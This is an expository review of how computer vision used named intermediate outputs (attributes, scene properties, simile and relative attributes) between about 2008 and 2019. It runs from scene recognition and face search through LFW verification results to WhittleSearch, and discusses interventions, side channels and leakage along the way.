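# Semantic intermediate representations in computer vision before concept bottleneck models

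## What it means to recognize images through named intermediate outputs

In computer vision, a semantic intermediate representation is a set of named outputs that a program computes from an image and then uses as input to a later decision. The names refer to things people can see and describe, such as a mustache, fur or the presence of water. Between about 2008 and 2019, many research groups built recognition, search and verification systems around such outputs. Most used attributes, which are named visual properties, such as "smiling" or "striped", that a classifier can learn to detect. The rival approach, end-to-end training, fits every layer to the final task alone and prescribes no meaning for the intermediate layers. End-to-end networks overtook the named designs in accuracy. The older idea returned in 2020 as the "concept bottleneck model", a name from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh,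 Nguyen and colleagues, 2020).

The earlier work raises the questions of whether a score labeled "striped" tracked stripes and why the field stopped using such scores. Both answers depend on how the parts of a system fit together.

### One photograph, two functions

The notation of Koh and colleagues suits the older systems as well. Write *x* for the image, a long list of pixel values. A function *g* maps *x* to *k* named scores, *c* = *g*(*x*), and a second function *f* maps those scores to the decision:

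$$y = f(g(x))$$

The function *f* receives only the scores in *c*. The bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For this dataset, *k* is 112, and each score corresponds to a yes-or-no question about a trait such as wing color or beak shape. The function therefore predicts the species from 112 numbers, while a color photograph of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000.

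Suppose a photograph shows a red-winged blackbird whose red shoulder patch is in shadow. In this example, which uses invented numbers, *g* returns 0.95 for "black wing" and 0.10 for "red shoulder patch", and *f* computes a total for each of two candidate species. The crow's total is twice the first score minus three times the second, or 1.6. The blackbird's total is the first score plus three times the second, or 1.25. The system classifies the bird as a crow because the crow's total is higher.

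A birdwatcher who sees the mistake replaces 0.10 with 1 and runs *f* again. The crow's score drops to −1.1, the blackbird's rises to 3.95, and the answer is now right. Replacing a predicted intermediate value and recomputing the final output is called an intervention. It changes a number inside the program, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone painted the bird. The named property also doesn't have to cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict the severity of arthritis without causing the arthritis.

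### What one changed score does to the decision

Many systems print a list of named properties next to their answer without having the form *f*(*g*(*x*)). Their displays can look identical to those of systems that do have this form. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to change the score for a property such as "red shoulder patch" and see whether the predicted species changes.

In a strict bottleneck, the final decision uses only the information in the named scores. Editing a score affects the decision only through *f*, the function that maps scores to a decision, so anyone who has the weights of *f* can calculate the new decision beforehand.

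Other systems add a side channel, a path from image to decision that bypasses the named outputs, so that *y* = *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)). Editing a named output still changes the answer, but by an amount that is hard to interpret. The direct path uses the same shadowed pixels and may contain its own unnamed estimate of shoulder color, so one input to the decision may now indicate red while another still indicates black. For this reason, Koh and colleagues hold that nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation once a side channel exists. But a side channel can improve accuracy. In *Objects as Attributes for Scene Classification*, Li, Su and colleagues described scenes by the responses of about 200 object detectors, found that combining these responses with ordinary image measurements clearly improved accuracy, and recommended the combination for future systems.

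Named scores can also serve only as an extra training target. A network learns to predict both the species and the attributes from shared layers, so the attribute labels influence what those layers compute. After training, however, the network doesn't use the attribute scores to compute the species scores, so changing an attribute score from 0.10 to 1 leaves the species scores unchanged.

The link between name and decision is weakest when the names are added after training. For example, someone might train a network on species labels alone, then fit a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "red shoulder patch" from the network's internal activations. Editing the probe's output does not change the predicted species. One could edit the activations instead, but Koh and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to change them for one concept without affecting the others. A successful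 probe shows that the information can be recovered from the network, but not that the network's decision depends on it.

Even the strict bottleneck guarantees only that the decision depends on a number labeled "red shoulder patch", not that the number measures redness. If most training photographs of red-shouldered birds also contain marsh reeds, *g* can predict this label accurately by detecting reeds. Scores are also real numbers, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.13 may carry information about the species that the name does not convey. This is called leakage.

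### The tools of the period

Around 2009, *g* usually started from low-level features rather than pixels. These features are hand-designed image measurements that a program computes before any learning of categories. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) lays a four-by-four grid over the area around a point and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) takes similar measurements on a dense grid over a whole window, and so captures rough outlines. GIST summarizes the entire image by the strength of edges at various orientations and scales in a few coarse regions. *Building the Gist of a Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2006) connected such global features with people's ability to grasp a scene in a single glance. Researchers often used precomputed features. For example, *A dataset for Attribute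 Based Classification*, from the Austrian research institute ISTA, provides 30,475 animal photographs with six precomputed feature sets.

None of these numbers stands for "wing" or "water". Li and colleagues use the common term "semantic gap" for the distance between such measurements and the goal of recognition. In their example, a photograph of sailing can share its texture statistics with a photograph of rowing and differ sharply from another photograph of sailing. People can tell which two show sailing because they notice the sailboats.

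The standard device for getting from features to a named score was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest margin between two groups of examples. Martin, in *Attributes*, a set of course slides, writes the problem out for a single attribute. With φ(*x*) for the feature vector of an image, the algorithm chooses weights *w* to

$$\text{minimize}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i$$

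subject to *w*·φ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for images that have the attribute and *w*·φ(*x*ᵢ) ≤ −1 + ξᵢ for images that lack it, with every ξᵢ at least zero. A small *w* means a wide margin. Each ξᵢ is the amount by which image *i* falls short of that margin, and the constant *C* sets the price of falling short. For a new image the score is simply *w*·φ(*x*). The yes-or-no labels, in Martin's account, came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Train 112 of these machines on 112 sets of labels and the result is a *g* for the bird photograph; one more layer of classifiers on top gives *f*.

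A convolutional network replaces the hand-designed measurements with learned ones. It slides small filters across the image and passes the results to further layers of filters. Training adjusts all the filters' weights to reduce the error on the training labels. A designer can name the outputs of one of the layers, but ordinary training doesn't require it.

Researchers compared all these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labeled images, by measuring accuracy on images held out from training. A system with named outputs has two accuracies, one for the final label and one for the names. Researchers usually treat high accuracy on the names as evidence that the names fit, but Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that learned spurious correlations can also score well if the validation set is skewed. For example, an output that detects reeds instead of the bird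 feature it is named for can score well if the held-out birds also sit among reeds.

### Named scenes before named objects

Scene recognition used named intermediate properties years before attributes became popular. In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) aimed to classify scenes without detecting objects, and first asked people which properties they used to tell scenes apart. Seventeen observers split 81 pictures into two groups, then four, then eight, and explained their criterion at each step. They were told not to use objects ("cars versus no cars") or scene categories such as street or beach. Openness was a criterion for 83 percent of the observers and naturalness for 77 percent. From these answers, Oliva and Torralba chose five properties, which they called the spatial envelope: naturalness, openness, roughness (mainly the size of a scene's major elements),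 expansion (the convergence of lines, as in a long street) and ruggedness (how far the ground departs from the horizon).

To estimate a property, they used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into striped patterns of different widths and orientations and gives the energy in each. They applied it in an eight-by-eight array of overlapping windows, compressed the result to fewer than 50 numbers, and took a weighted sum of them. They found the weights for openness by regression on 500 scenes they had ordered from open to enclosed. When observers ranked sets of twelve natural scenes by openness, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the program's and 0.92 with one another's.

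Oliva and Torralba then classified each image using only three of the named properties, which makes this a bottleneck. They assigned each new picture the most common category among its nearest neighbors and got about 89 percent right, even though the program had no list of the objects in the picture. The program chose among four categories of natural scene or, separately, four of urban scene, and the test included only typical examples on which observers had agreed.

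The naturalness score is a good early example of an output whose name doesn't match what it measures. It correctly classified 93.5 percent of about 5,000 new pictures as natural or man-made, but it measured the balance of edge orientations, with horizontal and vertical edges counting toward "man-made". It therefore misclassified forests of upright trunks as man-made and heavily textured man-made scenes as natural. A low naturalness score for a picture of pines would have misled a reader, even though it was calculated correctly.

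Oliva and Torralba had named the layout of a scene, but Vogel and Schiele (2004) named its contents. Their system classified local regions of an image as grass, rocks, foliage and so on, then summarized the image in a concept-occurrence vector, which records how often each kind of region appears. A picture that is half water and a third sand, for example, is probably a coast. These vectors worked better than low-level features computed directly from the image for retrieving six kinds of natural scene, from coasts to mountains. Names for contents are also easier to check than names for layout, because a person can look at a patch labeled "rocks" and disagree.

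Video retrieval applied the same idea with a much larger vocabulary. Broadcast archives were hard to search because color histograms and texture measures have little to do with what people type into a search box. *Towards a Large Scale Concept Ontology for Broadcast Video* (2004) described one way to connect the two, using a set of intermediate textual descriptors that could be applied reliably to the footage. *LSCOM Lexicon Definitions and Annotations* (Kennedy, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2006) documented the resulting vocabulary, the Large-Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia (LSCOM). Representatives of the intelligence community, ontology specialists and multimedia researchers selected 834 concepts, and the project rated them for usefulness, whether people could observe them and whether a program could plausibly detect them. Student annotators then made nearly 28 million judgments, marking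 whether each of 449 concepts was present in one key frame from each of 61,901 short stretches of news video.

The committee narrowed some concepts to what a still frame can show. "Earthquake" means wreckage from an earthquake, and "People_Crying" requires visible tears. But "Congressman" means any sitting member of the United States House or Senate, which a viewer can't tell from a frame without recognizing the face or reading a caption. A detector trained on that label has to learn something else, perhaps suits and podiums. Li and colleagues raise the related objection that this line of work trained each concept on entire frames, with no localized representation of the object.

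*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) brought the idea to object recognition. It used descriptions from a table of 50 animals and 85 attributes to recognize animals for which the system had no training images. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) proposed that the goal of recognition should be describing objects rather than naming them. A system could then report a "spotty dog", or describe an unfamiliar animal as "hairy and four-legged" where earlier systems would have returned "unknown".

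### What the designers wanted the names for

The most common stated purpose was learning from few examples or none. In *Visual Attributes*, Feris, Lampert and Parikh (2017) observe that the image collection ImageNet covered 30 groups of mushrooms, while nature has more than ten thousand species. Nobody will photograph and label a thousand examples of each species, but field guides already describe them. Search was almost as common a purpose. Shoppers could look for a certain kind of shoe, and police could look for a suspect using an eyewitness description instead of a picture. Feris and colleagues also list compact image representations for retrieval, and communication between people and machines, such as letting a user refine an image search by commenting on the results. Li and colleagues wanted robustness. They reasoned that detectors already trained on many images capture much of the variation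 in how an object looks, so a scene classifier built on them should be more stable and need fewer training scenes.

The sources discussed here rarely mention explaining decisions as a use of attributes. Martin's slides list face verification, image description for keyword search, and learning without examples. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012), reviewing earlier work, mention recognizing objects and faces, transfer to unseen classes, description, and finding parts. Feris and colleagues briefly mention that attributes can help explain machine decisions to humans.

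These priorities shaped the architecture. Recognizing an unseen animal from its description requires something close to a strict bottleneck, because there are no training images of the animal from which to learn a direct path. A search engine can stop at *c* and match the scores against the query, so it has essentially no *f*. A group competing on a benchmark with plenty of labeled images has every incentive to add a side channel, and doing so sacrifices nothing the group wanted. Koh and colleagues called the ability to intervene on such models "previously-unexplored". That description fits most of this work, although systems for interactive recognition, where a person supplies some of the attribute values, came close to allowing such intervention.

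## Describable face attributes and simile classifiers

FaceTracer, a search engine for photographs of faces, scores every face in its collection for named attributes such as "smiling" and "mustache", and answers typed queries directly from the stored scores. In *FaceTracer*, Kumar, Belhumeur and Nayar (2008) described a version with more than 3.1 million faces. A year later, their group at Columbia University used a longer list of attributes for face verification, which is deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

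Searching for faces by attribute requires each score to match its name, but verifying that two photographs show the same person does not. A search for men with mustaches goes wrong if the "mustache" score tracks something other than mustaches. Verification can still work with that score, as long as it is about the same in every photograph of one person and tends to differ between people.

### Searching faces by description

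To build the collection, Kumar and colleagues downloaded about 6.2 million images and ran a commercial detector that located faces and the corners of the eyes and mouth. They kept faces turned no more than 10 degrees from the camera, then shifted, rotated and stretched each one to put those corners in standard positions. A program can then find the hair or the nose by position alone.

Seven of the ten attributes described the person (gender, age, race, hair color, eyewear, mustache, smiling) and three described the photograph (blur, lighting, indoors or outdoors). People supplied 17,454 labels. For each attribute, the program then chose from 450 candidate measurements. Each candidate combined one of ten face regions, one of five kinds of pixel value (such as color or edge strength), one of three options for lighting correction (including none) and one of three ways to summarize the result.

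The program trained small SVMs on these candidates and ranked them with AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds a set of classifiers by repeatedly adding the one that does best on the examples the current set gets wrong. It then trained a single SVM on the two to six top-ranked measurements. Error rates ranged from 1.61 percent for lighting to 16.65 percent for age, where the labelers had disagreed about the categories. Choosing regions helped most with local attributes such as "smiling", where the error was 4.60 percent, compared with 13.54 percent for an earlier method that trained an SVM on the whole face.

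The indoor/outdoor classifier receives only the cropped face, with almost none of the surroundings, yet its error rate is just 12.15 percent. Its five top-ranked measurements are all color values, so it probably responds to how daylight tints and shades skin. That is good enough for finding photographs of children outdoors, but a portrait taken beside a large window might well be classified as "outdoor".

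Columbia University's *FaceTracer* classifies every face in advance, so a query needs only the stored labels. A dictionary links query words to attributes and turns "older men with mustaches" into three attributes. FaceTracer can therefore find photographs that text search misses because they have no captions. It also avoids relying on bad captions. The project page compares it with the photo site Flickr, where users often put the same tags on a whole set of pictures, including those the tags don't fit.

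To rank the results, FaceTracer converts each classifier's confidence into a probability and multiplies the probabilities, which prevents one very confident score from dominating. Four years later, *Multi-Attribute Spaces*, by Scheirer, Kumar and colleagues, used sums instead and gave two reasons against multiplying. Attributes such as "male", "beard" and "mustache" are correlated, so their probabilities aren't independent evidence. And for a long query, the collection may contain no face with every attribute. As an invented example, suppose one face has a probability of 0.6 for each of three requested attributes, while another has 0.98, 0.98 and 0.10. Multiplying gives 0.216 and 0.096, so the face that only vaguely fits ranks first, whereas adding gives 1.80 and 2.06, which puts the face with two clear matches on top.

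They also found that raw scores were not comparable across attributes, because a score of 0.5 could mean one thing for "pale skin" and another for "beard". To correct this, they fitted a curve to the scores just on the negative side of the decision boundary, which for "male" are the scores of faces that the classifier narrowly labeled female. The curve converts any score into an estimate of how likely people are to apply the label. In tests with hundreds of human judges, this calibration gave more relevant search results than the usual method, which assumed that each attribute's scores followed a bell curve.

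### From one face to a pair

In 2009, Kumar, Berg and colleagues noted in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* that existing verification programs made seemingly avoidable mistakes, such as confusing men with women or young people with old. Small changes in pose or lighting could also make a program mistake two similar pictures of one person for different people. The group reasoned that scores for traits like gender and nose size should vary less than pixel values.

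Their system first extracts low-level features from hand-marked regions of the aligned face, much as FaceTracer does. For each attribute, a greedy procedure then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever lowers the error most, up to a maximum of six. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel learns the attribute from the chosen features. It compares a new face with stored training faces and gives the nearest ones the most influence, so its decision boundary can be curved. Its output runs from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present). The 65 outputs for a face form its trait vector.

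The last stage compares two trait vectors. Write *aᵢ* for the score of attribute *i* in the first photograph and *bᵢ* for its score in the second. The system computes two numbers per attribute:

$$p_i = \big(|a_i-b_i|,\; a_i b_i\big)\cdot g\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i+b_i)\right)$$

The difference is small when the two scores are close. The product is positive when both scores have the same sign, meaning the classifier gives the same yes-or-no answer for both pictures. The factor *g* is the height of a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 at the average of the two scores. It gives more weight to scores near zero, because an SVM's training concentrates on the boundary between yes and no.

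Here is the calculation for two photographs and three attributes. All the scores are invented.

| Attribute | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Difference | Product | *g* | Weighted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.312 | 0.062, 0.150 |
| High cheekbones | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.399 | 0.080, −0.004 |
| Smiling | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.6 | −0.63 | 0.397 | 0.635, −0.250 |

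The mustache and cheekbone scores differ by the same 0.2, but the cheekbone difference counts for more because the two scores have opposite signs. The final classifier, another SVM with an RBF kernel, takes the six numbers in the last column as input, or 130 numbers when all 65 attributes are used. It is trained on pairs of photographs labeled "same person" or "different people". People smile in some photographs and not in others, so a large difference in "smiling" should have little effect on its decision, while a large difference in nose shape should have more.

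Kumar and colleagues tried simplifying the formula by using only the differences, using only the products, or leaving out the bell curve. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than one percentage point. The bell curve has a mild effect, since *g* is about 61 percent of its maximum even when both scores equal 1.

This is close to a strict bottleneck, with two qualifications. First, the final classifier also receives six inputs that aren't attributes: three head pose angles, the detector's confidence in that pose, and two measures of image quality based on image and file size. The group reported that this small side channel improved results slightly, mostly for faces turned away from the camera. Second, the effect of correcting a score is harder to predict than in the blackbird example, where anyone with the weights could work it out by hand. An RBF classifier has no single weight per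 attribute, so the effect of correcting "smiling" depends on all the other scores, and the only practical way to find it is to run the classifier again.

### How well the attribute names fit

Labeling was the expensive part of building attribute classifiers. Each of the 65 attributes required at least 500 labeled faces with the attribute and 500 without. Workers on Mechanical Turk received batches of 30 faces and marked those that showed a given attribute. Three workers handled each batch, and Kumar and colleagues kept a label only when all three agreed. In a month they collected more than 125,000 confirmed labels for less than $5,000, or about four cents each.

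Accuracy on held-out faces ranged from 64.49 percent for "wavy hair" to 95.50 percent for "color photo". Frowning, smiling and sunglasses were all near 95 percent. "Round jaw", "soft lighting" and "curly hair" were below 70 percent, which isn't far above guessing if the test faces were evenly split. These figures somewhat overstate the classifiers' accuracy on faces in general, because only faces that workers labeled unanimously were kept. The classifier for "attractive woman" reached 81.13 percent, although people disagree about who fits that label.

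The "male" classifier was right 81.22 percent of the time, which seems poor for a system meant to stop confusing men with women. FaceTracer's gender classifier had reached about 91 percent, but only on faces looking nearly straight at the camera, while the 2009 images included other poses.

In verification, though, many of these errors do no harm. If the classifier gives a woman with short hair a score of 0.6 for "male" in both photographs, the scores agree and correctly support a match. In a search, the same score would put her in the wrong list of results. Verification can use a repeatable score even if it doesn't accurately measure the attribute it is named after. The 2009 scores are still tied to their names because the group trained each attribute classifier on human labels first and left it unchanged while training the final classifier. If the group had adjusted both together to improve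 verification, the "male" score could have stopped measuring gender.

### Describing a face by comparison

Kumar and colleagues argued that many visual cues to identity cannot be described in words, or at least not concisely, so they added simile classifiers as a second kind of output to capture them. A simile classifier scores how much a region of a face resembles the same region of one reference person's face. Their example was an unfamiliar face with a mouth like Barack Obama's and a nose like Owen Wilson's.

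The simile classifiers cover 60 reference people, eight regions (including the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth) and six types of low-level feature. One classifier for each combination gives 2,880 scores per face. The training set for a reference person's nose contains up to 600 photographs of that person as positive examples and up to ten times as many photographs of other people as negative examples. Training uses only the nose region of each photograph. Having many photographs of the reference person matters because the classifier should learn what stays constant about the nose across poses and lighting.

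The photographs came from PubFig, a dataset of celebrities and politicians that the group collected by entering names into image search engines. Columbia University's *PubFig Download v1.0* lists 16,597 images of 60 people in the development set. None of these people appear in the benchmark the group used to test verification.

Simile classifiers don't require labels for facial features, which the group presented as an advantage. But they do require the identity of the person in each photograph, and this information is much closer to the system's final task of deciding whether two faces belong to the same person. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, later wrote this distinction into the benchmark's rules. Results that use extra training images labeled with attributes go into one category. Results that use extra images labeled with identities go into a more permissive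 one, because identity labels can be used to generate new pairs of "same" and "different" faces. Comparing attributes with similes therefore also means comparing two kinds of supervision.

It is debatable whether "a mouth like this person's" counts as a named output. In its favor, people do describe faces this way. An eyewitness might say that a suspect had a nose like a certain actor's, and a listener who knows the actor would learn something from that. The phrase also specifies the region and the person, so someone could compare the photographs and disagree with the score.

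The case against is stronger, mainly because of how the classifiers learn. A mouth classifier, for example, is trained to tell whether a mouth belongs to the reference person. The system then treats a stranger's score as a degree of resemblance, but the training labels contain no human judgments of resemblance, so the score could be high for reasons that no viewer would call likeness. Each phrase also covers six scores, one for each feature type. Two of these scores can conflict for the same mouth, and the phrase doesn't indicate how they differ. The phrase is also useful only to people who know the reference person's face. Scheirer and colleagues raised the practical objection that each new reference person requires more photographs and more training.

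A simile classifier compares part of a face to an example instead of describing it with an attribute. A person can roughly check the score by looking, but can't say which feature of the mouth it depends on. Correcting the score by hand would be even harder. Someone who sees that a "smiling" score is wrong knows the right value, but few people could say whether a nose's resemblance to a particular politician's should score 0.2 or 0.5.

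### The test on Labeled Faces in the Wild

The benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. Its main test consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs, about half of which show the same person, so random guessing is right about 50 percent of the time. The pairs are divided into ten groups. A system is trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, and this is repeated until each group has been the test group once. No person in the test group appears in the training groups.

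Kumar and colleagues reported their system's results and the first human results on this benchmark. They had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each pair and averaged the answers.

| Who or what judged the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attribute classifiers | 83.62% |
| Simile classifiers | 84.14% |
| Both together | 85.29% |
| People, original photographs | 99.20% |
| People, tight crop of the face | 97.53% |
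| People, surroundings only, face blacked out | 94.27% |

The combined system made 31.68 percent fewer errors than the best earlier method, which implies that the earlier method was about 78.5 percent accurate. These were the best results on the benchmark as of 2009, so using named outputs there did not require giving up accuracy.

The benchmark's curators later lowered the figures slightly. The face detector had failed on 53 of the 6,000 pairs, and the group that built the classifiers had assumed average performance on those, although the rules count a missing answer as wrong. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey of results by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, gives a corrected figure of 84.52 percent for the combined system. The same correction would lower the attribute and simile results by about three quarters of a point, so the order doesn't change.

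They also cautioned that the human scores are hard to compare with those of programs. Many of the people in LFW are celebrities whom the workers had seen before, while the rules forbid training a program on anyone in the test. Averaging ten answers presumably raised the human scores too. Researchers still widely cited these scores as a target, and networks trained on millions of labeled faces later reached them.

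People did surprisingly well without seeing the face. According to Columbia University's PubFig page, LFW often contains several photographs of a person from the same event, with similar clothes and the same background. A program could use these cues to match the event instead of the person, so Kumar and colleagues masked everything outside the face region.

The mask may not have removed the problem entirely. Seven of the 65 attributes describe the photograph: blurry, color photo, environment, flash lighting, harsh lighting, soft lighting and posed photo. Two pictures from one press conference will tend to have similar values for these even with the background blacked out, since FaceTracer had already shown that a cropped face is often enough to tell indoors from outdoors. Even if the attribute names are accurate, the final classifier could match two pictures because they share a setting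 rather than a person. Training it without those seven attributes would show how much they contributed, but the published results don't separate them.

PubFig provides a partial check. Besides the 60 people in its development set, it contains photographs of 140 others, from which the group made 20,000 test pairs. These images came from more varied sources than LFW's news photographs. Columbia University lists an accuracy of 78.65 percent for the attribute classifiers on this test, about five points below their LFW result. One would expect a drop of this size if shared events had helped on LFW, but also if PubFig's photographs were simply harder.

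### What combining the two adds

Adding similes to the attributes raised accuracy by 1.67 percentage points, or about 100 more correct answers on the 6,000 pairs. The 65 attribute scores must therefore have left out some information in the low-level features that helps to identify a person.

The experiment only weakly supports the argument that similes add information words can't express. The similes may instead have improved the measurement of traits that the attributes name but measure badly. A classifier that recognizes the nose of one broad-nosed reference person also provides a second estimate of nose size, and 2,880 extra scores can average out many errors. The gain is also about as large as the variation between the ten test groups, which had a standard deviation of 1.58 points for attributes alone and 1.23 for the combination. Both systems were tested on the same groups, so a group-by-group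 comparison might still show a consistent gain, but the reported averages aren't enough to tell.

Adding attributes to similes also improved accuracy by 1.15 points, or about 69 pairs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that simile classifiers may confuse a man and a woman who both have eyes like Salma Hayek's and a nose like Meryl Streep's, while an attribute classifier for gender would not. Simile classifiers look at separate regions of the face, so they capture a property of the whole face only if it shows up in those regions.

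The gap to human performance is much larger than either gain. People who saw only a tight crop made errors on 2.47 percent of pairs, and the combined system on 14.71 percent, about six times as many. Part of the gap must come from inaccurate attribute classifiers, since the one for wavy hair is right less than two thirds of the time. It is harder to say how much comes from the choice of attributes. A direct test would be to have people supply the attribute values for each face and run the final classifier on those. Any remaining errors would be due to the list of attributes or to the final classifier.

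By September 2010 the group had retrained its classifiers and extended the list to 73 attributes. The journal version, *Describable Visual Attributes for Face Verification and Image Search* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2011), covers the search engine and the verification system together, treating attributes in both as labels that describe how an image looks. Its best result on LFW was 85.54 percent (84.78 percent after the curators' correction), about a quarter of a point, or some 15 pairs, better than in 2009.

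The abstract of Kumar's doctoral thesis, *Describable Visual Attributes for Face Images*, which Columbia University posted online in 2017, some years after he wrote it, gives the fullest general case for attributes. People can combine attributes into descriptions as broad or as specific as they need. A program can learn an attribute once and apply it to new people or categories without more training. And a small number of attributes can distinguish a much larger number of things. For example, 20 independent yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million combinations. Real attributes fall well short of that because they aren't independent. Nearly everyone with a mustache is male, so if a face is known to have a mustache, the attribute "male" adds little information.

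The thesis also describes the classifiers as measuring the presence, absence or degree of an attribute. The claim about degree goes beyond the training described in 2009, in which workers marked only whether a face was smiling. A face that scores 0.8 is further from the boundary between smiling and non-smiling faces than one that scores 0.6, but it doesn't necessarily have a bigger smile.

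## Relative attributes and image search by comparison

Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, traced the mismatch between a "smiling" classifier's score and the size of a smile to the yes-or-no labels used to train it. In one of their examples, the actor Hugh Laurie has an ambiguous expression, so annotators will disagree about whether he is smiling. They can more easily agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson in a second photograph and more than Jared Leto in a third. A relative attribute ranks images by how much of a property they have.

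### Learning an order

Parikh and Grauman learn a separate ranking function for each attribute:

$$r(x) = w\cdot x$$

Here *x* is the image's feature vector (GIST, plus a color histogram for faces), and *r*(*x*) is a single number for how strongly the image shows the attribute. The training data are pairs of images. In an ordered pair, image *i* shows more of the attribute than image *j*. In a similar pair, both show about the same amount. The algorithm chooses the weights *w* to

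$$\text{minimize}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\Big(\sum \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum \gamma_{ij}^2\Big)$$

subject to *w*·(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ for every ordered pair and |*w*·(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)| ≤ γᵢⱼ for every similar pair, with every ξᵢⱼ and γᵢⱼ at least zero. The scores of an ordered pair should differ by at least 1 in the right direction, and ξᵢⱼ is the shortfall. The scores of a similar pair should be equal, and γᵢⱼ is the permitted gap. Without the similar pairs, this is almost the SVM problem from the first section, applied to differences between images, and *C* has the same role.

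Suppose two features describe a face: the height of the mouth corners and the amount of teeth showing. In the training pairs, a slight smile ranks above a neutral face, a grin ranks above a slight smile, and a laugh ranks level with the grin. With the invented values below, the constraints become 2*w*₁ ≥ 1, 2*w*₂ ≥ 1 and *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 0 if no errors occur. When *C* is large, the solution is very close to *w* = (0.5, 0.5).

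| Photograph | Mouth corners | Teeth | Ranking score | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Slight smile | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grin | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Laugh | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column comes from an ordinary SVM trained on the same four photographs, with the first labeled "not smiling" and the others "smiling". The mouth corners are enough to separate the two groups, so the SVM gives teeth no weight. It classifies all four faces correctly, but it scores the grin no higher than the slight smile and the laugh higher than the grin, because its training does not control the order of faces away from the boundary.

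Parikh and Grauman compared scores from ranking functions with scores from classifiers on Oliva and Torralba's 2,688 outdoor photographs, which cover eight kinds of scene, and on 800 PubFig photographs of eight celebrities. The ranking functions correctly ordered 89 percent of held-out scene pairs and 82 percent of face pairs, while the classifier scores correctly ordered 80 and 67 percent.

However, the order treated as correct was defined by category. One colleague of the two researchers ranked the eight celebrities on each attribute, and every photograph received the rank of the person in it. Every picture of Johansson therefore counted as smiling more than every picture of Leto. The same eight people appeared in both the training and test pictures, so a "smiling" function could score well by recognizing faces. The test also favored the ranking functions because they had trained on category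 orders, while the classifiers had trained only on yes-or-no labels.

In *WhittleSearch*, Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2012) later asked people to compare individual photographs. The category order for "smiling" contradicted 23 percent of their answers, so a function that reproduced that order perfectly would have got those comparisons wrong.

### Placing a class without photographs

Comparisons can also describe a class for which the program has no training images. For example, a person might say that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits. Parikh and Grauman model each known class as a bell-shaped distribution over the attribute scores, then use such statements to position the new class's distribution.

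Suppose giraffes have an average furriness score of 1 and rabbits 4, and neighboring classes are 1 apart on average. Given that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits, the program puts bears at 2.5, halfway between the two. Given only that bears are furrier than giraffes, it adds the average gap to the giraffes' score and puts bears at 2. For an attribute with no stated comparison, it uses the average and spread of all training images. Otherwise, the new distribution's covariance, which describes its width and shape, is the average over the known classes. The program assigns a test image to the class whose distribution makes the image's attribute scores most likely. It classifies using only these scores, so the method is a strict bottleneck.

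The main tests used six known and two unseen classes. One baseline was the yes-or-no method of Lampert and colleagues. The other kept the bell-shaped distributions and the comparative descriptions but replaced the ranking scores with classifier scores. The ranking version beat both baselines, except that it only matched the second when the number of known classes was reduced to three. It also performed well when the descriptions compared an unseen class with more distant classes instead of its closest neighbors.

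The yes-or-no baseline was severely handicapped on the scenes because its six attributes could not distinguish some of the classes. Tall buildings, inner-city scenes and streets have identical answers, and so do coasts, open country and mountains. The eight scene classes have only four distinct descriptions among them, so even perfect attribute classifiers could average no more than 50 percent correct across the classes. Among the faces, Miley Cyrus and Scarlett Johansson have the same answers for all eleven attributes. Rankings separate these classes without adding any attributes. The second baseline is a fairer test of the ranking functions, since it also had the comparative descriptions.

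Parikh and Grauman also tested whether people could use the comparisons. Eighteen participants read automatically generated descriptions based on three attributes and chose the matching image from three candidates. They chose correctly 48 percent of the time with relative descriptions and 34 percent of the time with yes-or-no descriptions, the latter being close to the one in three expected from guessing.

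### "Like this, but more formal"

Kovashka and colleagues used these rankings for image search. In ordinary relevance feedback, a user marks results as relevant or irrelevant, and the program has to infer the reason. Their system, WhittleSearch, lets the user state the reason, for example by asking for shoes like the ones shown but more formal.

Before any search, the program learns a ranking function for each attribute and scores every image in the collection. The user types a query such as "black shoes", picks one of the results and says how the desired shoe differs from it. Each image that satisfies the statement gets one point. The program re-ranks the collection by total points and shows the new top results, and the user can then add more statements.

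Suppose the user wants a shoe more formal than one that scores 0.4 for formality and less shiny than another that scores 0.6 for shininess. A shoe with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfies both statements and gets two points. One with 0.7 and 0.8 gets one point, and one with 0.2 and 0.9 gets none. Each statement narrows the group of top-scoring images, but the program never discards an image, so it can still rank the images when none satisfies every statement.

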